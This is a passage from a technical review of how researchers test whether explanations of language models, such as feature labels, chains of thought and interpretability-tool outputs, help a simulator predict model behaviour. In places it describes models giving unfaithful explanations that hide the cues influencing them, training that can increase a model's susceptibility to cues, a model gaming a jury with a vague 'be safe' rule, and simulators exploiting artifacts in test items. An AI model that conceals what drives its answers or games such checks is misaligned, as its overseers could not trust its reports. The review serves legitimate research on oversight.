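Fuzzing has a similar problem, with average scores mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Paulo and colleagues, who used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each feature, reported a typical score of 0.76, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. If a version of the test barely distinguishes good labels from guesses, its scores can't be reliable, and this evidence isn't enough to dismiss fuzzing altogether. Van der Ben and colleagues limit their conclusions to the set-ups they tested, which had one simulator and one layer from each target.

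### What the scores can still support

An average over many features can be informative even if individual scores are noisy, provided that everything else stays the same. Lee and colleagues compared ways of presenting activations to the explainer. OpenAI had listed every token next to its activation. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the plain text followed by a list of the most active words, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The gain is small but several times the margin of error, and in blind ratings they also rated the new format's labels higher. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the format made no clear difference. Both findings are credible because each comparison used the same neurons, simulator and scoring method.

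Paulo and colleagues' typical detection score was 0.74, while van der Ben and colleagues' averages were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70. This difference doesn't show that the first team's features were easier to understand, because the two teams also used different targets, explainers, simulators and numbers of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers report these choices and repeat the test with several random draws before they attribute a difference to the autoencoder. They suggest a minimum intraclass correlation of 0.5 and at least twice the overlap among top features expected by chance.

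Scores for single features need far more testing than they usually get. If the errors in separate draws are independent, the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements gives a rough estimate of the number of draws needed. Detection would need about 14 draws per feature on Pythia and about 39 on Apertus to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. A researcher who used a single draw to pick the ten features with the best simulation scores, perhaps to steer the model, could expect a second draw to confirm at most one of them.

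## Using prediction to grade interpretability tools and to train explanations

People usually look up what a feature means to find out why a model did something. If labels and other readings of a model's activations help with this, they should also help a simulator predict the model's behaviour, and researchers can test whether they do. Researchers can also train a model by rewarding it for explanations that lead a simulator to correct predictions.

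### Turning odd behaviour into test questions

Most tests of this kind plant a hint in the prompt, so the researchers know in advance what might have influenced the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE (short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The researchers run the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
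2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to test ideas about the cause. The target gives 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
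4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers drop the weakly supported ones.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. Apparently the parameter names suggested a range, and Gemma gave that range even after working through the arithmetic correctly.

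Karvonen and colleagues take their right answers only from the measured effects of the edits, not from Opus's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these effects into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard claims in between. The gap is useful because, for a behaviour that occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses typically differ by about 10 points by chance.

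The false claims are plausible because each comes from an idea that Opus proposed testing. For example, the surrounding script could easily have caused the randomNum error. The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the effect couldn't be reproduced. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

### Three tools and no gain

The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions it could query one of three tools up to five times:

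- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activation at a chosen token in free text
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at a chosen token, with their labels

The table shows how Opus and two other simulators scored on the Gemma claims. Each score is the chance that the simulator gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

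| What the simulator had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any simulator, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also gave no gain when Qwen3-8B was the target, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Changing the number of queries or tokens made no difference, and neither did restoring the claims that the filters had removed. Another model, Claude Fable 5, also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, so poor prompting is not a very likely explanation for these results.

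It is hard to know how much the predictions could have improved, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them. But in the test with a reasoning target, the tools also failed to help on the claims where the baseline simulator had been unsure, which is where extra information should have been most useful.

The interpretability tools' output did affect the simulator's predictions. In an earlier run, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch but had no channel name, so it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. From the conversation alone, the simulator gave a 56% chance that changing this default would change Gemma's behaviour, which it did. The natural-language autoencoder then described the activations in terms of famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The simulator attributed the name to xQc's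 fame and lowered its estimate to 32%.

In another case, the tool corrected the simulator's prediction. Gemma had mistaken an odd piece of code for a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the simulator at first attributed this error to the surrounding code. But the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned only compiler optimisation, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The simulator raised its estimate that the error would persist without the surrounding code from 25% to 72%, and the error did persist.

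Overall, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. When the descriptions didn't mention a cause, Opus may have taken that as evidence that there was none.

### Why the tools might not have helped

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions ever stated a cause. For 479 claims where the edit to the prompt changed the behaviour, a judge model searched the descriptions for a statement that the edited part was responsible. It found one for only 3 claims (0.6%). When the judge searched the descriptions of every token, not just those the simulator had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2%.

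The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the baseline prediction improved its score by just 0.001, so the simulator could apparently get the same information from the conversation.

The researchers offer several possible reasons. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or trace the calculation from one part of the model to the next. Or activations may contain that information, but current tools fail to extract it. The simulator may also have needed better instructions or more support, although the night of automated adjustment makes this less convincing.

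All three tools had done well in earlier tests, where an investigator had to find a quirk that researchers had fine-tuned a model to hide. One such model had learned to keep a word secret. Fine-tuning had added something out of place, so an investigator could look for concepts that were active at the start of the model's reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" caused the error, and anyone reading the prompt could see them. A tool that reports activity related to maximums and minimums adds very little, because the hard part is knowing that those words were the cause.

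Tools that change activations might do better than tools that only read them, but CHIVE excludes them because changing the model's internals comes too close to running the experiment whose result the simulator has to predict. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) gave two models moral dilemmas, with and without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, but a search found only 4 of 500 responses that openly acknowledged it. By transferring activations between the two versions of the prompt, the researchers traced much of the suggestion's influence to the question itself and to "filler" such as spaces and line breaks. This is an advantage over reading the model's reasoning, but the researchers began by running the model both ways, so their result doesn't show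 that a tool could have predicted the effect.

Defenders of interpretability tools could reply that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and the models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, but the result is a reasonable challenge to the idea that the tool was needed to think of these hypotheses.

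The benchmark favours the baseline in one respect. Every claim began as an idea that Opus came up with and could test by editing the prompt, which leaves out causes that no language model would think of or that no edit could isolate. Internal tools may be most useful for finding such causes, such as a model's private suspicion that it was being tested. The null result is therefore strong evidence that these tools don't help explain a single odd response to a capable reader, but weaker evidence about other uses, like searching thousands of conversations for signs of trouble.

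### Rewarding explanations that a simulator can use

A simulator that grades explanations can also be used to train a model to write explanations that score higher. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does this for chains of thought. In its main experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the counterfactual input is the same question without the cue.

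The target answers the original question, which contains a cue, and a version without the cue. A simulator then reads the original question with the target's chain of thought and answer, and predicts the target's answer to the version without the cue. The chain of thought passes if the prediction is correct. The simulator also makes a baseline prediction without the chain of thought. If reading the chain of thought changes whether the prediction is correct, the example counts five times as much in training.

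An untrained copy of the target rewrites the chains of thought that fail. This copy can see how the target answered both questions. If the cue changed the answer, the copy is told to argue strongly for the answer given without the cue, then state that it is switching because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the copy must say so. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely.

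In one example, a user asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no, calling the matter minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The model still gives in to the user, but a reader can now tell that it would otherwise have answered yes.

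With rewriting, the score reached 78% in two hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many chains of thought and is trained towards those that score well, took more than ten hours to reach the same score. Rewriting also worked better on kinds of cue that were not in the training data.

### Planted cues and ordinary questions

Hase and Potts score the results on planted cues with a measure that combines two success rates:

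√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

A model that always blames the cue or never mentions it will score poorly, because either habit makes one of the shares zero. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 35 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

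Explaining the test to a model also helped, but much less. Telling Qwen3-235B in the prompt that a simulator would use its reasoning to predict its answers to related questions raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

The researchers then tried general counterfactuals, for which a language model writes a related question, perhaps by reversing the original or asking about something else of the same kind. Here training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. This gain is on a different scale from the earlier one, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The 2-point gain also didn't always come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved even when it couldn't see the chain of thought, which suggests that the target's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the benefit of reading the chain of thought grew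 from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. There was no gain on MMLU.

Another experiment suggests why general counterfactuals are harder. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to say in advance how a cue would affect it. The model could not know which cue was coming, so it guessed. For example, it might discuss a note marking the correct answer when the counterfactual question cited a professor. A model explaining an ordinary answer has a similar problem, since almost anything about the question could change.

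Training also barely helped with cues that argue *against* an answer, such as a comment reading "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". The score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for persuading cues rose from 34% to 72%. The dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often, 18% of the time compared with 22%, so the model had nearly as much influence to report. It had trained on these cues and learned the training examples perfectly, but it couldn't apply what it had learned to new questions. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble with negation. Even so, a model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have done better. It seems to have learned only to admit when it has accepted a suggested answer.

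### Learning to predict and learning to explain

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data in two ways. In the first, they showed the target one of its own past conversations and a claim about the effect of an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. The targets were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, each trained on roughly 40,000 claims.

This training generalised well. Both models improved on new conversations, on scenarios from a tool that probes models for bad behaviour, and on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. On the new conversations and scenarios, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same material. In one test with cues, a user gave an opinion about who was to blame in a dispute, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every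 time. Afterwards, it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't. The larger model still predicted changes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

A model's correct answers to such questions are not directly useful, because anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happens. An explanation could be more useful, since it might point to a cause nobody had thought to ask about. The second kind of training therefore taught the target to write a full report like the investigator's, listing the causes, the edits that supported them and the measured effects.

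Five simulators, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, then used these reports to predict the effects of edits. Before training, the targets' explanations helped none of the simulators, unlike in Mayne and colleagues' study of decisions about structured records. After training, the reports helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that the reports contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

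The same report can help a weak simulator and hurt a strong one. Suppose its implied predictions are right 65% of the time. A simulator that is right 55% of the time on its own will gain by following the report, while one that is right 75% of the time will lose unless it can tell which statements to ignore. Neither result alone measures the report's quality, so a test that uses only a weak simulator could make a misleading explanation look like progress.

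The test with users' opinions shows the difference between the two kinds of training. When Qwen3-8B had to explain its verdict after learning to write reports, it cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't, so it had learned to cite the opinion but not when to do so. This may be partly because the investigator's reports describe the results of real experiments, while the target learned to write similar reports without running any. The larger model did somewhat better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't.

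In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between predicting and explaining. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether the insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between predictions and real effects rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the same models' explanations still often failed to mention the insertions that had influenced their answers. The researchers then rewarded a model for explanations that mentioned the insertion if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between mentions and real effects also reached about 0.66, without any simulator. As with Hase and Potts's method, though, the training transferred poorly from one kind of change to another.

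### What a reward from one simulator teaches

Rewarding explanations for a simulator's accuracy encourages any text that leads the simulator to the right prediction. When researchers plant a cue, that text is nearly always a statement of whether the cue mattered, which is what they want. There are more ways to earn the reward with unhelpful text when the explanation can be about anything.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handles different kinds of request. The model wrote a rule for each kind, and a judge decided whether its actual responses followed the rule. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving the same rule, "be safe", for everything. A judge can read that rule as requiring almost any response, depending on its own idea of safety. The researchers therefore replaced the single judge with a jury of eight, whose instructions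 favoured different moral theories. These judges should reach the same verdict when a rule is precise and disagree when it is vague. The researchers also required the rules to state specifically what the model would refuse.

The training made Llama's rules more useful to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the reward. Gemini used the rules to predict whether Llama would refuse new requests. Before training, they made its predictions slightly worse, with a Normalized Simulatability Gain of −9%. After training, the gain was 81%, so Llama had not just learned to raise its own jury's score. But when the researchers instead trained Llama to change its responses to fit its rules, the jury's score also rose while Gemini's gain fell to −29%, so a rising reward did not guarantee that the rules would help a different reader.

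Some successful rules were still odd. One request was for help identifying minority applicants who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Llama was willing to help. Its trained rule on hate speech was that it would not give instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives or the home addresses of public figures. All eight jurors decided that the response followed the rule, despite instructions to reject any rule that didn't address the request. The rule may well improve predictions, because it implies that Llama refuses only extreme requests. But someone who wanted to know how Llama handles discrimination would have to infer that from what the rule omits.

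The reward can affect the target model's behavior as well as its explanations. In Hase and Potts's method, a chain of thought gets the extra weight for helping only if the simulator would otherwise have been wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the target's answer. The training therefore encourages the target to be influenced by cues as well as to admit that influence. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that rate.

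The choice of simulator made little difference when they used rewriting, probably because the rewriting instructions already specify what to say about the cue. With reinforcement learning alone, most of the simulators they tried gave weak results, and the best one could reason before it predicted. The general counterfactuals also depend on the simulator, because the researchers kept only questions on which the simulator and the target disagreed about the right answer. An explanation that corrects one simulator's mistaken expectations may be useless to a simulator that never had them. Researchers who train against one simulator should therefore test the explanations on others, including stronger ones, since CHIVE's strongest simulators were the ones that the trained reports misled.

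## Scores earned without using the explanation

A simulator may score well with an explanation that contains nothing about how the target model works. The explanation may reveal the answer. The simulator may be able to do the target's task itself, and so hardly need an explanation. Or the test items may contain clues that the test's designers never noticed.

### Explanations that give away the answer

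In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to correct for label leakage. Their targets were versions of T5, a small language model, that answered multiple-choice questions and explained each answer. The simulator, another copy of T5, read a question and its explanation and predicted the target's answer to that question. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and one of the options was "exhaustion", so the simulator could pick it without reading the question.

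Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. They estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations for these questions leak. They wanted to know whether explanations also help in some other way.

They trained the simulator with the question or the explanation sometimes missing, so that it could make three predictions for each case: from both, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking. Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) averages the gains in the two groups:

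LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

The baseline for each gain is the simulator's accuracy when given only the question. The groups count equally regardless of size, because the leaking explanations would otherwise nearly always dominate.

In another version of the example with the invented loan model, the simulator has to predict the same decision that the rationale explains, and 80 of the 100 rationales leak.

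| | Leaking (80) | Non-leaking (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the rationale | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Right with the rationale | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Gain | +25 points | −25 points | +15 points |

The raw gain is 15 points, but LAS is ½ × (25 − 25) = 0. The rationales helped only when they revealed the decision, and the others tended to mislead the simulator.

On the commonsense questions, the adjustment changed which model's explanations looked best:

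| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 14.7 |
| A model that answers, then explains its answer | 92% | −1.3 |
| A model that argues for every option, then chooses | 89% | 10.3 |
| A model that writes an explanation, then answers from it | 82% | 3.8 |
| A model that explains without reference to its answer | 81% | −7.1 |

The explanations from the model that answers first score highest on raw accuracy, but on LAS they are no better than giving no explanation. Those from the model that argues for every option have LAS scores close to those of human explanations. The margins of error are about 2 to 4 points, and the model that argues for every option still scored higher on LAS than the one that answers first when the researchers retrained everything with two other random seeds.

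The adjustment relies on a rough test of leakage. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 cases and judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak. The scores also depended on which model was the simulator. In a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 with T5 but −1.1 with RoBERTa.

Asking people to rate the explanations would not have solved the problem, because crowdworkers' ratings had no clear relationship with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

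### Why the adjustment was not enough

LAS limits the influence of leaking explanations but still gives them credit whenever they correct a prediction. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested it with sentences that only stated the correct answer. On commonsense questions, these sentences scored 50.6 points, compared with 36.5 for human explanations. On yes-or-no questions, every such sentence leaked, so the non-leaking group was empty and LAS was undefined. On the same questions, a statement that only combined the question with its answer scored 13.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the relevant facts that people had supplied.

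Jiang and colleagues proposed making the words that leak the answer useless to the simulator. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and identify the words that model relies on. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. They train the simulator on all the versions, penalising it for relying on anything that changes between them.

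One of the yes-or-no questions was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation listed facts, such as that people can ride horses. The new measure is how much an explanation reduces the simulator's uncertainty about the answer, and explanations of this kind scored 0.115. Adding a sentence that stated the answer raised the score only to 0.119, and that sentence alone scored 0.038.

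This handles leakage better, but it measures how well an explanation supports the correct answer, so a sound argument would score well even if the target had never used it.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) disagree that a leaked answer should score badly. They argue in *FRAME* that the target's answer, offered as its own explanation, should get the highest score because nothing could be more consistent with the answer. This makes sense for catching a model that argues for one option and chooses another, but much less for learning why the model chose as it did, since the answer alone gives no reason.

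A simpler defence is to withhold explanations of the cases the simulator has to predict, as Hase and Bansal did with their students. But the simulator may still work out the answer on its own.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the target

Poché and colleagues withheld explanations in this way in ConSim, their 2025 test of concept explanations. The targets were text classifiers that, for example, sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, went through up to three stages:

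1. It read a description of the task and, in some conditions, the concepts that mattered most for each class.
2. In most conditions, it then saw 20 texts with the target's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicted the target's output on 20 new texts, without any explanation of them.

Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced the target's right and wrong predictions, but explanations still made no clear difference when the simulator could see the real class names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts".

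Chan and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that when a simulator has learned from large amounts of text, it is hard to separate the explanation's contribution from what the simulator already knew. They recommended simulators without this earlier training, but that is hardly an option when the simulator has to be a general language model that can read any explanation.

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with four newer simulators: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six datasets and added two kinds of explanation, attributions and written rationales. The results broadly matched the 2025 ranking of concept methods and also supported the suspicion about shortcuts.

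In one baseline, the simulator was given only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the target's predictions. Its predictions still matched the target's more than 70% of the time on several datasets. If the target classifies 50 of 100 texts correctly, a simulator that always gives the correct label matches it on only those 50 and scores 50%. To score 70%, a simulator must also reproduce at least 20 of the target's 50 errors, or 40% of them, and this one had no information about the target.

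Almost any reader might guess "surgeon" from a biography of a physician who performs operations, so a predictor could anticipate that error without the explanation. Some of the target's "errors" may also be cases where the dataset's label is wrong and both models are right. In either case, balancing right and wrong predictions removes only part of the advantage of being able to do the task.

The shortcut is clearest on IMDB film reviews, where the simulators classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the target classifier's answers. Given only the class names, every simulator identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. But they all agreed with the target on only about half of the reviews, with or without explanations.

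Across all the datasets, concept explanations typically improved the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three points. Attributions gave a significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any of the three. These three simulators agreed on about 85% of their predictions, which suggests they solved the task in much the same way. Every kind of explanation lowered Llama's scores, perhaps because it was the weakest of the four simulators.

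### Bad explanations or inattentive simulators?

A small gain could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators didn't use the information they had. Poché and colleagues lean towards the second possibility because the same pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three simulators. It seems unlikely that all the explanations failed independently, though the researchers don't rule it out.

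They also compared two concept methods on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. A sparse autoencoder gave the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for "dentist", which is clearly relevant. Singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist" and for "physician", which would be of little help in telling the three professions apart. Yet Qwen's average score was 0.712 with either method.

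The comparison is suggestive, but these were only the first concepts listed for each class, and the simulator could see others. In two of the three conditions behind the average, it also had 20 examples of the target's predictions. The good concept might therefore have been redundant rather than ignored.

Explanations helped most clearly on an emotion dataset, where the simulator had to separate labels such as anger, annoyance and neutral. Poché and colleagues see this as further support for their hypothesis, since a simulator is more likely to use the explanation when the task is difficult. A difficult task also leaves more room for its score to improve.

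The researchers tried to remedy this by instructing Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", but this generally lowered the scores. Misunderstanding the task was apparently not the simulators' only problem.

All of this evidence comes from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. Poché and colleagues say that their results do not establish that the explanations went unused. They also warn that the results may not apply to larger models, and explanations did help larger simulators in the study by Mayne and colleagues, mostly on records for which the target's answer was hard to guess. But a stronger simulator is also better at solving the task on its own, so using a larger model will not necessarily remove the shortcut.

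### Hiding the class names

ConSim's remedy was to replace class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. A simulator may recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to learn from the examples or the explanations which number stands for surgeons before it can answer correctly. In the 2025 study, explanations clearly helped when the names were hidden, and the differences between methods became much easier to see.

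The replication shows that this remedy creates a new kind of leakage. Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" is the name of a class. When the target predicts Class_0, the explanation is "surgeon". That explanation contains no information about how the target recognises surgeons, but it lets the simulator translate the numbers back into names and solve the task as before.

With real class names, this baseline scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. With hidden names, it beat every other method, scoring 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best of the real methods, and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

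Even if the explanations also hid the class names, "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" would identify dentists as surely as the word "dentist" does. ConSim's rankings are therefore hard to interpret. A method may have done well because its concepts described what the target relied on, or because they made the hidden class easy to name. For a concept like dentistry, both could be true, and the score can't distinguish between them.

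### Clues in the test items

In tests of feature labels, the way software assembles the test passages can reveal the right answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Xupeng Chen looked for such clues by scoring simple rules that used neither the label nor the text.

The main example is fuzzing, in which a simulator judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. A typical test has 20 passages in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. In the active passages, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In the inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random.

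That fixed number is the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. But this average includes weakly active tokens, which don't get marks. As a result, the inactive passages have more marks on average, 3.6 compared with 1.9.

Chen therefore tried a rule that only counts the marks. It answers "no" if a passage has the fixed number used for inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. In the test of one GPT-2 feature, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right. Over 500 features and 1,001 stored tests, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing scores 0.5.)

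The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule is given the fixed number in advance. Chen also tried a version that uses only the marks in the test and answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer than the largest count there. On 500 new features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of features from a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show whether this rule or the language models did better. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction also reproduced the order of the passages in every stored test, which is good evidence that it is correct.

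The stored tests also contain a clue about position. Most of the active passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the activation peaks on the ninth token, because the software cuts the passage around the peak. A simulator that predicted activity only on the middle token would have an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. This kind of problem also occurs in the current version of EleutherAI's tool, which marks the same position in every inactive passage. A rule that checks this position scores 0.978 on passages built that way.

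### A clue is not proof of cheating

Language models did not necessarily earn their scores by counting marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about chance, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Llama had evidently not relied on the marks, and presumably used the label and the text instead.

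The evidence on position is more mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 points less likely to accept an active passage when its middle token was unmarked, while Llama was only about 4 points less likely. Such passages may be harder to judge for other reasons, but then Llama should have had trouble with them too.

A model trained on the test data can learn to make predictions without labels. Chen trained a small language model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages would activate a feature. On new features, it scored 0.526 when trained with the labels and 0.438 when trained without them. The labels raised the score by only 0.088, so the first score alone could make them seem more useful than they were.

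To see what labels contribute without the position clue, Chen cut passages from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Predicting activity on the middle token then gave a correlation near zero. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The scores with the right labels are much lower than many published scores, but they are better evidence that the simulators used the labels.

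The paper doesn't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A clue that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. Jev's scores on the original passages and the new ones had a rank correlation of 0.73 over 49 features, and a preplanned test for distortion found none. However, that test was weak. It missed the distortion in all 200 attempts when Chen added a position clue for half of the features.

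The evidence is firmer for one published comparison, between a large and a small sparse autoencoder for the same Gemma model. The larger one had scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing, and removing the clue from the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores vary when researchers change the set-up, but their method could not have found this clue, because a clue that is present in every set-up causes no variation.

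### Controls

Each of these shortcuts calls for a different check, and a study that uses only one can easily miss the others.

- *No explanation.* This baseline accounts for what the simulator already knows and for most clues in the items, but not for leakage.

- *Shuffled explanations.* The simulator reads an explanation that belongs to another case or feature. If it does as well as with the right one, the gain came from something generic, such as having more text to read. This check can't detect leakage either. If a loan rationale ends with "so I refuse", shuffling will attach it to some applications that the model approved. The simulator will then do worse, and the original rationales will look informative even if they only stated the decision.

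- *An explanation that only gives the answer.* This is the check for leakage, and the class-name baseline of Poché and colleagues is an example. A real explanation that can't beat it may still be informative, but the score is no evidence that it is.

- *Rules that ignore the explanation.* Researchers should report the best score that a simple rule can get from the construction of the items. Chen would count a score as evidence about a label only if the simulator beats every such rule with the right label and fails to do so with a shuffled one. This is a strict standard. Llama would fail it on Neuronpedia's original tests, although it seems not to have used the marks. Where possible, it is better to remove the clue and test again.

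- *More of the target's errors.* Including as many wrong predictions as right ones makes solving the task less rewarding, but a simulator may still share many of the target's errors. Reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions, as Chan and colleagues do in one of their checks, makes this easier to see. Tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge help more, though they may be less like the tasks people care about.

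- *Several simulators.* These should include strong ones. Researchers should report each result separately, because an average could have hidden the opposite effects on weak and strong simulators that Karvonen and colleagues found.

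## Vague labels that still predict

A simulator can make nearly perfect predictions from a label that is far too broad for a reader to learn what the feature responds to. This can happen even if the test items contain none of the clues that Chen found. Most features rarely activate, and random text contains few passages that would show that a label is too broad.

### "Scientific terms" for chemical elements

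Suppose a feature is active only on the names of chemical elements. In 100,000 passages, it is active in 100 (0.1%). Its label, "scientific terms", fits 2,000 passages (2%), including all 100 active ones.

Suppose the simulator in a detection test answers yes whenever a passage contains a scientific term. It will classify every active passage correctly. It will also classify 98.1% of the inactive passages correctly, because only 1,900 of those 99,900 passages contain a scientific term. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 99%.

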